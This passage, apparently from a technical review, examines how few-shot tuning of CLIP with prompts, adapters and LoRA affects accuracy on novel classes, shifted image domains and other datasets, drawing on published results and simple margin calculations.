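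With 16 shots on DTD and FGVCAircraft, all three at first improved accuracy on test images of both base and novel classes. After a breakpoint, base accuracy kept rising but novel accuracy fell. Farina and colleagues call this second phase specialisation rather than overfitting, because the model is still getting better at new images of the base classes.

In the plots for FGVCAircraft, the breakpoint comes within roughly the first 225 of 8,000 budgeted steps for LoRA, 125 for BitFit and 1,250 for LayerNorm tuning. CLIP-LoRA has the same budget, so nearly all of its training happens after accuracy on novel classes has begun to fall. That would help to explain its drop in accuracy on those classes.

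The supplement to *Rethinking Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Two Stages* (2025) shows the same two phases on UCF101 and EuroSAT. But on ImageNet and SUN397, LayerNorm tuning has no breakpoint, and novel accuracy levels off. These datasets have many classes and therefore many more training images, which may be enough to constrain such a small set of parameters. On Food101 and OxfordPets, base accuracy also stalls or falls just after the breakpoint, so the second phase does look like overfitting there.

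It isn't clear why Ma and colleagues' novel-class curve lacks the first phase. Their prompt started from random numbers, whereas LoRA, BitFit and LayerNorm tuning start from the frozen model with a sensible handwritten prompt. The datasets and CLIP version also differed.

### Continuing for the base classes only

Farina and colleagues use the breakpoint in their method, Two-Stage Few-Shot Adaptation (2SFS). For the first 60% of the steps, 2SFS tunes the LayerNorm parameters in both encoders. It then freezes the encoders, initialises a linear classifier with the text feature of each base class, and trains only that classifier for the remaining steps. At test time, it uses the trained classifier rows for base classes and encodes novel class names with the text encoder from the end of the first stage.

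The second stage changes neither the image features nor the novel text features, so it cannot affect novel classes when the model scores them on their own. In effect, training stops early for the novel classes and continues for the base classes. The design also works with other modules. The results below are averages over the 11 datasets for ViT-B/16 with 16 shots.

| Part trained in the first stage | Single stage: base (%) | Single stage: novel (%) | Two stages: base (%) | Two stages: novel (%) |
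|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp's text prompt | 82.69 | 63.22 | 83.49 | 68.27 |
| Separate deep prompts in both encoders | 84.21 | 71.79 | 84.53 | 73.69 |
| LoRA | 85.32 | 70.63 | 85.97 | 73.65 |
| LayerNorm parameters | – | – | 85.55 | 75.48 |

Switching to two stages raises novel accuracy by five points for CoOp, three for LoRA and two for the deep prompts, without lowering average base accuracy. For LoRA, it cuts encoder training from 8,000 steps to 1,440. This is good evidence that a large part of the harm comes from training the shared module for too long. Overlong training does not account for all of it, since all three methods still average below the frozen model's 74.22% on novel classes. Only the LayerNorm version beats the frozen model on average, and it does better on eight of the 11 datasets.

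Individual datasets can still get worse. For example, two-stage CoOp falls from 54.74% to 50.76% on EuroSAT's novel classes. The test also scores base and novel classes separately, so these results don't show how a trained classifier row compares with an untrained text feature when both are options for the same image.

A fixed switching point suits some datasets better than others. With 16 shots, the first stage lasts 2,880 steps of up to 32 images each, which is about 12 passes through the 8,000 training images in ImageNet's base half but more than 1,100 passes through the 80 in EuroSAT's. Farina and colleagues attribute 2SFS's weak result on EuroSAT, a harmonic mean of 79.29 that is below several other methods, to these repeated passes. When they reduced the batch to a single image, which cut the first stage to 36 passes, the harmonic mean rose to 84.32.

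### One epoch against full training

*PERL* (Carnemolla, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) compares adaptation methods after a single epoch to see what each can do with very little training. It also lists results for the methods' usual training lengths. The methods include MMA, which puts small adapters inside both encoders, and MMRL, which adds trained vectors to the encoders' middle layers.

| Method | One epoch: base (%) | One epoch: novel (%) | Usual length: base (%) | Usual length: novel (%) |
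|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 70.73 | 70.74 | 82.69 | 63.22 |
| CoCoOp | 74.90 | 72.35 | 80.47 | 71.69 |
| MaPLe | 75.69 | 72.30 | 82.28 | 75.14 |
| PromptSRC | 77.45 | 74.34 | 84.26 | 76.10 |
| MMA | 75.18 | 75.73 | 83.20 | 76.80 |
| MMRL | 70.92 | 74.27 | 85.68 | 77.16 |

With longer training, CoOp gains 12 points on base classes and loses 7.5 on novel ones. CoCoOp loses less than a point on novel classes, and the last four methods gain on both groups. Whether longer training harms generalisation therefore depends on which parts of the model can change and what constrains them. PromptSRC, for instance, has a loss that keeps it close to the frozen model.

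About three quarters of MaPLe's average gain on novel classes comes from FGVCAircraft alone, where it scores 11.90% after one epoch and 35.61% after full training. CoOp's full-training figures are identical to those Zhou and colleagues published, so its one-epoch and full-training runs may differ in more than length.

On ImageNet and SUN397, CoOp's novel accuracy first rises above the frozen model's, then falls below it. On ImageNet, it goes from 68.14% with the frozen model to 70.57% after one epoch and 67.88% after full training. On SUN397, the corresponding figures are 75.35%, 77.30% and 65.89%. Farina and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with other modules, and these results suggest that learned prompts can also help early in training.

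On FGVCAircraft, by contrast, novel accuracy drops from the frozen model's 36.29% to 20.09% in the first epoch, and base accuracy drops from 27.19% to 20.90%. EuroSAT shows the same pattern. After one epoch, the learned prompt is worse than the handwritten one for both groups of classes, so it cannot have specialised in the base classes at the expense of the novel ones. More training greatly improves base accuracy on both datasets, but the early loss on novel classes persists, with novel accuracy on FGVCAircraft recovering only to 22.30%.

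### Why early stopping is hard

When a model gets worse with training, the usual remedy is to check its accuracy regularly on labelled images set aside from training and keep the best version. Ma and colleagues consider this unrealistic in few-shot learning, where there are hardly enough images to train on.

More images of the base classes would not solve the problem, because accuracy on them does not show when accuracy on the novel classes starts to fall. In most of Farina and colleagues' curves, base accuracy is still rising at that point, so choosing the version with the best validation score would select one from well after the breakpoint. In the previous section's invented example, the base margin also gives no sign of the step at which the novel prediction goes wrong.

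Copying a stopping point from another dataset is more practical. Farina and colleagues chose their 60% by comparing harmonic means on ImageNet's validation images, which required labelled images of ImageNet's novel classes. They then used that value for all the other datasets. The best value for LoRA was 30%, so the choice has to be made separately for each kind of module. In the supplement to *Rethinking Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Two Stages*, they acknowledge that one value may not suit every dataset and call for a stopping rule that needs no validation set.

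Another option would be to leave some base classes out of training and use them as stand-ins for novel ones. This leaves less training data, and EuroSAT has only five base classes. A prompt change may also affect the stand-ins differently from the real novel classes, since its effect depends on the class names.

Even a perfect stopping rule could not always avoid a loss. Where novel accuracy falls from the first epoch, as with CoOp on Caltech101, it is highest before training, and any gain on base classes comes with a loss on novel ones. After one epoch, CoOp's average accuracy is already 3.5 points below the frozen model's on novel classes and only 1.4 points above it on base classes.

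## Adapters, caches and low-rank updates

CoOp uses the same prompt for every class, so training it on the base classes also affects novel classes. A linear probe, TaskRes and the Tip-Adapter cache avoid this because they keep separate parameters for each trained class. CLIP-Adapter, MMA and LoRA do affect novel classes, because they change the features of every image. MMA and LoRA also change the features of every class name.

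In the table, $t_k$ is the frozen text feature of a trained class and $t_n$ is that of a novel class. A tilde marks features from a changed encoder.

| Module | What training adds | Score of trained class $k$ | Score of novel class $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Classifier row $w_k$ | $f^\top w_k$ | None, or $f^\top t_n$ as a fallback |
| TaskRes | $t'_k = t_k + \alpha x_k$ | $f^\top t'_k$ | $f^\top t_n$ |
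| Tip-Adapter | Stored features $f_i$ of class $k$ | $f^\top t_k + \alpha \sum_{i \in k} e^{-\beta(1 - f^\top f_i)}$ | $f^\top t_n$ |
| CLIP-Adapter | $f^{*} = \alpha A(f) + (1-\alpha) f$ | $f^{*\top} t_k$ | $f^{*\top} t_n$ |
| MMA | $\alpha A(z)$ added to a layer's output | $\tilde f^\top \tilde t_k$ | $\tilde f^\top \tilde t_n$ |
| CLIP-LoRA | $\gamma BA$ added to a weight matrix $W$ | $\tilde f^\top \tilde t_k$ | $\tilde f^\top \tilde t_n$ |

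### Separate parameters for each class

Novel classes compete only with each other in the base-to-novel test, so TaskRes and Tip-Adapter make exactly the same predictions for them as the frozen model. So does a linear probe if the user falls back on the text encoder for these classes. With the standard handwritten prompts, novel accuracy then averages 74.22%. This would do well in the usual rankings, since a module with that novel accuracy would need a base accuracy of only 80.6% to match CLIP-LoRA's harmonic mean of 77.28.

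These modules don't lose much accuracy on the trained classes either. For 16-shot training on all classes, Ghiasvand and colleagues list average accuracies of 80.8% for TaskRes, 80.7% for Tip-Adapter with trained features and 83.0% for CLIP-LoRA. The linear probe is weaker because it doesn't use the text encoder's information about the class names. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 and 16 shots, Zhang and colleagues report 56.13% for the linear probe, 60.33% for the frozen model and 65.51% for their trained cache.

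The cache becomes a problem when trained and novel classes appear in the same list. It adds only positive scores, and only to trained classes, so it can only raise them relative to novel ones. Suppose an image of a novel class has a cosine of 0.27 with its own class name and 0.25 with the name of a trained class. With CLIP's multiplier of 100, the text scores are 27 and 25, so the frozen model classifies the image correctly. Suppose also that the cache holds 16 images of the trained class, each with a cosine of 0.7 to the test image. With $\beta = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$, each one adds $e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22$. Together they add about 3.6, which raises the trained class to 28.6 and makes the prediction wrong.

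TaskRes has no such built-in bias, but it fits its vectors only to images of trained classes, so training doesn't constrain how those vectors score images of other classes. A linear probe's scores for trained classes may not be on the same scale as the cosine scores for new ones. The standard test evaluates trained and new classes separately, so it doesn't detect these problems.

In one variant of TaskRes, Yu and colleagues first tuned the text encoder's final projection layer, which every class name passes through, and then trained the per-class vectors on top. With ViT-B/16, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.07% to 73.90% but lowered average accuracy on the four shifted versions from 60.63% to 59.49%. Both TaskRes variants still beat the frozen model's shifted average of 57.18%.

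### A shared correction to the image feature

Zhang and colleagues point out that their cache has much the same form as CLIP-Adapter, because both compare the test image with a set of vectors and turn the results into a correction. The cache adds this correction to the scores of particular classes, whereas CLIP-Adapter adds it to the image feature, which the model then compares with every class name, whether or not the adapter was trained on that class.

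For novel classes $C$ and $D$, the margin becomes

$$f^{*\top}(t_C - t_D) = (1-\alpha)\, f^\top (t_C - t_D) + \alpha\, A(f)^\top (t_C - t_D)$$

The first term is the frozen margin on a smaller scale, which cannot change the prediction by itself. The second depends on $A$, which has only seen images of trained classes. If $A(f)$ favours the wrong class by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the frozen margin, the prediction flips. (Rescaling $f^{*}$ to length one doesn't affect the sign.)

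If the frozen features score the correct class 0.02 above a wrong one, $A(f)$ must score the wrong class more than 0.08 higher to change the prediction at $\alpha = 0.2$, the best setting for ImageNet. At 0.6, the best setting for the textures of DTD, about 0.013 is enough. By this formula, the adapter should most easily cause errors on novel classes in the datasets that need the most adaptation. Gao and colleagues did not measure this effect, because they tested only classes with training images.

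Removing the frozen features lowers accuracy even on the trained classes. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the frozen feature from CLIP-Adapter and drops its ImageNet accuracy to 59.05%, below the frozen model's 60.46%. Yu and colleagues found a larger effect on the text side. An adapter whose output replaced the frozen text features scored 28.03% on ImageNet with one shot and 54.13% with 16, against 60.33% for the frozen features. Adding its output to the frozen features gave 63.17% with 16 shots, and TaskRes's separate vectors gave 64.75%.

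The blending weight $\alpha$ also complicates comparisons between methods. Gao and colleagues tried different values of $\alpha$ on each dataset and reported the best result. Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues report in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* that leading few-shot methods need this kind of tuning on each target task to beat a simple linear probe. Someone with only 16 images per class may not have the extra labelled images this tuning requires.

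### Changes inside the encoders

MMA, from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MMA*, adds adapters to layers 5 to 12 of both encoders. If $z$ is the input to a layer, the adapter computes

$$A(z) = W_{\text{up}}\,\delta\big(W_{\text{shared}}\,\delta(W_{\text{down}}\,z)\big)$$

and the layer outputs its usual result plus $\alpha A(z)$. Here $\delta$ is a nonlinear function, and the image and text adapters at the same depth share the middle matrix. A novel class name passes through the text adapters and its images through the image adapters, so both sides of the comparison change.

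Yang, Zhang and colleagues added no adapters to the lower layers because of an experiment on the frozen model. They trained linear classifiers on the features of one layer at a time to identify which dataset a sample came from. This was easier with features from higher layers, which they took as a sign that lower layers hold more general knowledge. That evidence is indirect, but a second experiment supports their choice: moving the lowest adapter up to layer 5 raised novel accuracy substantially and left base accuracy about the same.

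Raising the scale $\alpha$ from the chosen value of 0.001 to 0.01 lifts average base accuracy from 83.20% to 84.27% but cuts novel accuracy from 76.80% to 74.32%, almost the same as the frozen model's. Lowering it from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduces base accuracy to 79.40% and novel accuracy to 75.57%. A moderate change to the features therefore helps both base and novel classes, while a larger one helps only the base classes.

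They also trained the original weights of the last few layers in both encoders, which gives a direct comparison between a small module and ordinary fine-tuning.

| Part trained | Base (%) | Novel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen CLIP) | 69.34 | 74.22 |
| All of layer 12 | 80.77 | 74.08 |
| All of layers 10–12 | 83.02 | 74.55 |
| All of layers 8–12 | 83.77 | 73.77 |
| All of layers 5–12 | 83.21 | 70.95 |
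| MMA adapters in layers 5–12 | 83.20 | 76.80 |

Fully tuning layers 5 to 12 gives the same base accuracy as MMA but nearly six points less on novel classes, so the adapters' advantage here can't come from fitting the base classes less well.

MMA's gain over the frozen model is less certain. About 60% of it comes from EuroSAT, where novel accuracy rises from 64.05% to 82.34%. On StanfordCars and Flowers102, MMA loses nearly two points. *Auxiliary Descriptive Knowledge for Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Model* (2025) includes another comparison, in which the frozen model scores lower than in the first. MMA still averages 71.0% on novel classes, against 71.7% for the frozen model, and loses almost seven points on EuroSAT.

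CLIP-LoRA, which changes every layer, averages 85.32% accuracy on base classes and 70.63% on novel ones. It is less accurate than the frozen model on novel classes in nine of the 11 datasets. The table shows how its accuracy differs from the frozen model's on six of the 11.

| Dataset | Change in base accuracy (points) | Change in novel accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FGVCAircraft | +22.91 | −10.26 |
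| StanfordCars | +20.56 | −9.35 |
| Flowers102 | +25.83 | −9.19 |
| Food101 | −3.26 | −4.55 |
| EuroSAT | +40.56 | −1.55 |
| DTD | +30.71 | +2.94 |

The worst losses on novel classes are on fine-grained datasets. A model can gain a lot on base classes without losing much on novel ones, since EuroSAT and DTD have the largest base gains in the table and little or no novel loss. On Food101, LoRA makes the model worse on both base and novel classes, as CoOp does.

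MMA's higher novel accuracy than CLIP-LoRA may come from shorter training rather than from its design, including its frozen lower layers. MMA trains for five epochs, or 25 updates on EuroSAT and about 1,000 on SUN397. CLIP-LoRA trains for up to 8,000 updates, which can continue far past the point where novel accuracy starts to fall. MMA's advantage doesn't come from having fewer trainable parameters, since it has about three times as many as CLIP-LoRA. Nobody has compared the two at equal training length and equal base accuracy.

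### Forgetting after full fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of loss in fully fine-tuned models and called it concept forgetting. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on one dataset, then trained a linear probe on its image features for another. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy compared with a probe trained on the original model's features.

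They used a probe because zero-shot accuracy doesn't distinguish between two problems. Tuning may destroy the information that separates the classes, or it may preserve that information but move the image features out of alignment with the text features. A newly trained probe can adjust to the misalignment, but the zero-shot classifier can't.

Six established fine-tuning methods all caused forgetting. Depending on the method, average probe accuracy on eight other datasets fell by 0.85 to 6.7 points after tuning on EuroSAT and by 2.1 to 11.1 points after tuning on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Methods that penalised changes to the weights had the smallest losses. Larger models forgot less. When Mukhoti and colleagues tuned on ImageNet with the ordinary loss, the average drop was 4.0 points for ResNet-50 and 2.3 for ViT-L/14.

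*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and measured zero-shot accuracy. Both methods kept the text encoder frozen and trained a new linear classifier for the target task. Full fine-tuning also updated the whole image encoder, while LoRA added rank-8 updates to the image encoder's query and value weights and trained the final projection. Each run lasted six epochs, with three random seeds at each of four learning rates.

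The targets were EuroSAT, OxfordPets, DTD and GTSRB, a dataset of 43 types of German traffic sign. After tuning, Xia recombined the adapted image encoder with the frozen text encoder and tested it on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 everyday classes), Food101 and ImageNet-R. Retention is the percentage of the original zero-shot accuracy that remains after tuning. For each target, the table uses the learning rate with the best validation accuracy.

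| Target and method | Accuracy on target (%) | Retention, CIFAR-100 (%) | Retention, Food101 (%) | Retention, ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, full | 97.2 | 41.2 | 83.6 | 73.7 |
| EuroSAT, LoRA | 95.2 | 86.4 | 99.0 | 97.2 |
| OxfordPets, full | 88.3 | 21.8 | 39.7 | 29.4 |
| OxfordPets, LoRA | 89.9 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| DTD, full | 71.8 | 21.4 | 33.8 | 38.4 |
| DTD, LoRA | 71.2 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 85.5 |
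| GTSRB, full | 94.6 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 19.7 |
| GTSRB, LoRA | 80.8 | 67.2 | 97.6 | 95.7 |

The frozen model scores 61.33% on CIFAR-100, so 7.0% retention means an accuracy of about 4%. LoRA retains far more than full tuning in every row. The comparison is fair on three targets, where LoRA comes within two points of full tuning's accuracy or beats it, but not on GTSRB, where LoRA learned the traffic signs much less well. LoRA still loses about a third of its CIFAR-100 accuracy after training on traffic signs and about 15% after training on textures. Retention also depends on the test dataset, as the same GTSRB run loses only 2.4% on Food101.

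These losses look far worse than those of Mukhoti and colleagues, and the trained classifier may be part of the reason. Suppose tuning applied the same rotation $R$ to every image feature and every classifier row. The target scores would not change, since $(Rf)^\top (Rw_k) = f^\top w_k$, but the zero-shot score would change from $f^\top t_n$ to $(Rf)^\top t_n$. The training loss doesn't discourage this because it doesn't involve the text features. A new linear probe trained on the rotated features would perform as well as before. CLIP-LoRA and MMA train against the text encoder's own output, which puts at least some pressure on them to keep images and class names aligned. Xia's retention figures are therefore not a reliable guide to how those methods behave.

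### Predicting the loss from internal features

Xia also looked for a way to predict retention without labelled images from other tasks. The most accurate signal was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two sets of features are. It takes a few hundred unlabelled target images and collects their features from one layer of the frozen model in the rows of a matrix $X$, and those from the tuned model in $Y$. After subtracting the mean from each, it computes all the dot products between images, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Then

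$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\|K\|_F\, \|L\|_F}$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Xia averaged this over the 12 layers. A value of 1 means that the images have the same relations to one another as before. On EuroSAT, the selected runs averaged 0.802 for full tuning and 0.900 for LoRA.

Over the 48 runs on EuroSAT and OxfordPets, ranking by CKA agreed closely with ranking by CIFAR-100 retention (rank correlation 0.960). The correlation was already 0.959 after the first epoch. Xia then repeated the test on DTD and GTSRB, which were not in the original analysis, and got 0.952 at the end of training and 0.938 after one epoch. The strong early correlation is less surprising given that the learning rate peaks in the first epoch, when the typical run makes 40% of its total weight change.

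Xia had initially hypothesised that forgetting would show in how widely the image encoder spreads its attention over an image, but that signal reached only 0.361. Attention broadened in some set-ups and narrowed in others, depending largely on the dataset, and the direction had little relation to forgetting.

Part of the 0.960 correlation comes from large differences between set-ups, such as LoRA against full tuning. Within a single dataset and method, the average correlation is 0.787. The 48 runs also come from only 16 distinct set-ups, too few to show that CKA is better than simpler measures, such as how far the output features have moved. Using CKA to choose a model helped modestly on EuroSAT. Among runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, the one chosen by CKA had 50.1% retention, while a random pick would average 41.2%. CKA also doesn't change when all the features rotate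 together, so it would not detect the kind of misalignment described above if that happened alone, though the correlation suggests that it rarely does.

All of this comes from one model family and short training runs, and a correlation can't show that changed features cause the forgetting. Xia did make one direct intervention, which was to average the weights. With $\theta_0$ as the frozen encoder's weights and $\theta_1$ as the fully tuned ones, the mixed encoder has weights

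$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

On EuroSAT, moving only halfway from the pretrained weights to the fully tuned ones ($\alpha = 0.5$) raised CIFAR-100 retention from 43.9% to 90.8%, while EuroSAT accuracy was still 94.5%. LoRA did about as well, with 95.2% accuracy and 86.4% retention. A fully tuned model can therefore keep most of its zero-shot ability if its weights end up closer to their starting values. This suggests that small modules forget less partly because they usually change the model less, and the effect of MMA's scale $\alpha$ is consistent with this.

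Lowering the learning rate was not enough to achieve this in Xia's grid, since full tuning on EuroSAT retained only 55.0% even at the lowest rate. Where the weights change also matters. Tuning only the last layer at a high learning rate changed the encoder's weights more than a full-tuning run at a lower rate, yet it retained 83.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.3% for the full-tuning run.

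## New image domains and new datasets

A tuned prompt often keeps part of its gain when the classes stay the same and only the kind of image changes. This depends heavily on the set-up, as two runs of CoOp trained on ImageNet show. The first used ViT-B/16, 16 shots and a prompt of four vectors. The second, by Ma and colleagues, used ResNet-50, four shots and 16 vectors.

| Test images | ViT-B/16, frozen (%) | ViT-B/16, CoOp (%) | ResNet-50, frozen (%) | ResNet-50, CoOp (%) |
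|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.73 | 71.51 | 58.18 | 59.74 |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.83 | 64.20 | 51.34 | 52.52 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.15 | 47.99 | 33.32 | 31.42 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.77 | 49.71 | 21.65 | 22.25 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.96 | 75.21 | 56.00 | 53.51 |
| Average of the four shifted sets | 57.18 | 59.28 | 40.58 | 39.93 |

In the first run, the gain shrinks from 4.8 points on ImageNet to an average of 2.1 on the shifted sets, but it stays positive on all four. In the second run, CoOp gains on the two sets of photographs but loses on sketches and on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R.

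The two runs differ in encoder, shots and prompt length. The original CoOp experiments varied the encoder and the prompt length separately at 16 shots, which helps to distinguish their effects. The table gives changes from the frozen model in percentage points.

| Encoder | Shots | Vectors | ImageNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 16 | +1.56 | −1.90 | −2.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 16 | +4.77 | −0.58 | −1.04 |
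| ResNet-50 | 16 | 4 | +5.15 | +1.35 | +0.60 |
| ViT-B/32 | 16 | 16 | +4.80 | −0.38 | −1.54 |
| ViT-B/32 | 16 | 4 | +4.29 | +0.66 | −0.21 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16 | 16 | +5.19 | +0.56 | +0.36 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16 | 4 | +5.00 | +1.74 | +1.18 |

All three factors seem to matter. With ResNet-50 and 16 shots, shortening the prompt from 16 vectors to four turns both losses into gains. Long prompts also need more images. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2025) lists one-shot ImageNet accuracy for CoOp with ViT-B/16 as 65.7% with 16 vectors, which is below the frozen model, and 68.0% with four. At 16 shots, the longer prompt is slightly ahead.

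The role of training length is less obvious. The original ResNet-50 runs trained for 50 epochs on the ImageNet training images. Ma and colleagues followed the same schedule, so their four-shot run had only about a quarter as many updates. When they restricted the prompt to the directions it moved in during the first 10 epochs, it beat the frozen model on all four shifted sets, with 34.73% on sketches and 57.58% on ImageNet-R. Training 16 vectors on four shots therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy on shifted sets.

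The size of the gain also depends on the handwritten prompt used for comparison. The frozen ViT-B/16 in the first table uses the single phrase "a photo of a {class}". *MERGETUNE* (2026) reports a frozen ViT-B/16 that scores 68.34% on ImageNet and averages 59.47% on the same four shifted sets, slightly more than CoOp. The difference between the two frozen models probably comes from better handwritten prompts, since averaging many templates raises ImageNet accuracy by a similar amount. If so, a user could get about the same robustness gain as CoOp without training.

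Later methods have added little on this test. *ProCAP* (Abbas, Daneshfar and Abdar, 2026) compares eight of them, from MaPLe to its own, and all average between 60.2% and 60.9% on the shifted sets. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) gives 61.6% as the best published CLIP result it found, excluding methods that use extra data or adapt during testing.

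Tuning that discards the text encoder or changes the whole network can greatly reduce accuracy on shifted datasets. A 16-shot linear probe on ViT-B/16 features comes within a point of the frozen model on ImageNet but averages about 11 points less on the shifted sets. In *MERGETUNE*'s comparison, fine-tuning the whole model on the full ImageNet training set raises accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 61.90% to 70.61% but lowers it on ImageNet-A from 50.12% to 36.62%.

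### How a prompt can learn the look of its training images

A small calculation shows how the same prompt can help in one domain and hurt in another. Write an image feature as $f = \mu + c$, where $\mu$ is the average feature of all images in its domain and $c$ is what distinguishes this image from that average. The margin of class $C$ over class $D$ is then

$$f^\top(t_C - t_D) = c^\top(t_C - t_D) + \mu^\top(t_C - t_D)$$

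The second term is the same for every image in the domain, so it acts as a fixed bonus for one of the two classes. Tuning on photographs adjusts the text features until the sum works for photographs. An improvement in the first term should carry over to sketches if a sketched zebra differs from the average sketch in roughly the same way as a photographed zebra differs from the average photograph. A shared prompt helps in this way by separating the class names that both domains share. But sketches have a different $\mu$, so a bonus that suits photographs may be wrong for them. If tuning raises the first term by 0.02 and lowers the bonus for sketches by 0.03, the margin on sketches shrinks by 0.01.

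Gan and Wei (2026), in *SHED*, tested a related idea on frozen CLIP by subtracting estimated domain averages from the image features and the average over all classes from the text features. Without any training, this raised accuracy from 57.5% to 60.0% on DomainNet, which shows the same classes as photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and quick doodles. But accuracy on VLCS fell from 81.7% to 79.7%. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) suggests that the VLCS domains differ mainly in viewpoint and background, which a single average may describe poorly.

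*Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) reports that the phrase "A random style of a {class}" slightly improved frozen CLIP's accuracy with ResNet-50 but generally lowered it with ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14, especially on VLCS. The style wording in a prompt therefore affects accuracy, and learned vectors could pick up a style description that fits only the training domain.

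### Training on several domains and holding one out

Training on several domains should discourage this. Researchers usually train the model on all domains but one, then test it on the domain left out, using the same class list throughout. They repeat this for each domain and average the results. Gan and Wei compare methods on five such benchmarks.

| Method | PACS (%) | VLCS (%) | OfficeHome (%) | TerraIncognita (%) | DomainNet (%) |
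|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 96.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 33.4 | 57.5 |
| CoOp | 96.0 | 81.1 | 83.5 | 47.0 | 59.8 |
| CoCoOp | 95.7 | 83.1 | 84.3 | 50.4 | 60.0 |
| Full tuning of the image encoder | 96.1 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 60.9 | 59.9 |
| SHED | 97.6 | 85.4 | 87.7 | 62.5 | 63.9 |

Gan and Wei cite CoOp's results on PACS and VLCS as evidence that CoOp can significantly impair CLIP's generalisation. This evidence is weak, because CoOp trails CLIP by only 0.2 and 0.6 points on those benchmarks and outperforms it on the other three. The results for individual domains are stronger evidence.

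TerraIncognita contains pictures of animals from four locations. CoOp gains between 15 and 30 points at three of them, but at the fourth, L100, where the frozen model was strongest, accuracy falls from 51.2% to 41.4%. CLIPood, a method that tunes the image encoder, reaches 73.9% on L100, so the other locations did contain useful information about it. DomainNet shows a milder version of this pattern. CoOp gains on all five held-out domains of drawings, paintings and graphics but drops from 83.4% to 81.7% on photographs, again the frozen model's best domain. In that run, the prompt was trained on everything except photographs, which the handwritten prompt already suited.

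If the harm comes from mixing the look of an image with its class, separating the two should help. *Domain-Invariant Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses separate prompt vectors for domains and classes, and beats CoOp on every held-out domain of Mini-DomainNet. It also generalises better than a version in which domains and classes share all their vectors. *Latent Domain Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) learns three latent domains from the images instead of using domain labels. It averages 4.8 points above frozen CLIP over four benchmarks, with weaker results on PACS and TerraIncognita.

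*Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) criticises these benchmarks as too limited for models like CLIP because they have few classes. Frozen CLIP already scores 96% on PACS, which leaves little room for improvement.

### From ImageNet to ten other datasets

In cross-dataset transfer, the class names change too. The results below are for ViT-B/16 with 16 shots on ImageNet. The frozen model's scores come from *MERGETUNE* and the others from the comparison by Abbas and colleagues. MMRL (2025) has the highest average among the earlier methods they list.

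| Dataset | Frozen CLIP (%) | CoOp (%) | CoCoOp (%) | MMRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 93.30 | 93.70 | 94.43 | 94.67 |
| OxfordPets | 89.10 | 89.14 | 90.14 | 91.43 |
| StanfordCars | 65.70 | 64.51 | 65.32 | 66.10 |
| Flowers102 | 70.70 | 68.71 | 71.88 | 72.77 |
| Food101 | 85.90 | 85.30 | 86.06 | 86.40 |
| FGVCAircraft | 24.90 | 18.47 | 22.94 | 26.30 |
| SUN397 | 62.60 | 64.15 | 67.36 | 67.57 |
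| DTD | 44.30 | 41.92 | 45.73 | 45.90 |
| EuroSAT | 48.30 | 46.39 | 45.37 | 53.10 |
| UCF101 | 67.60 | 66.55 | 68.21 | 68.27 |
| Average of the ten | 65.24 | 63.88 | 65.74 | 67.25 |
| ImageNet (training classes) | 66.73 | 71.51 | 71.02 | 72.03 |

CoOp's average loss of 1.4 points is much smaller than its loss in the base-to-novel test, probably because ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes constrain the prompt more than a few dozen classes of flowers or aircraft do. CoOp's small loss on ImageNet's own novel classes is consistent with this explanation.

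A few datasets account for much of the change in these averages. Nearly half of CoOp's net loss comes from FGVCAircraft. Almost all of CoCoOp's half-point gain over the frozen model comes from SUN397, and the two are practically equal over the other nine datasets. MMRL improves on all ten, though about half of its gain comes from SUN397 and EuroSAT. ProCAP has an even higher average, 70.02%, but Abbas and colleagues start its prompts from templates written for particular datasets, such as "a centered satellite photo of a" for EuroSAT. If the transfer test also used these templates, ProCAP's lead may partly reflect knowledge of the target datasets.

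Results for the same method also vary between runs by amounts that are large compared with the differences between methods. *PPOM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 64.91% for its own run of CoOp, a point above the original result and only 0.3 points below the frozen model. Its run of KgCoOp scores 40.47% on EuroSAT, while *MERGETUNE* lists 46.04%. That gap alone changes KgCoOp's ten-dataset average by more than half a point.

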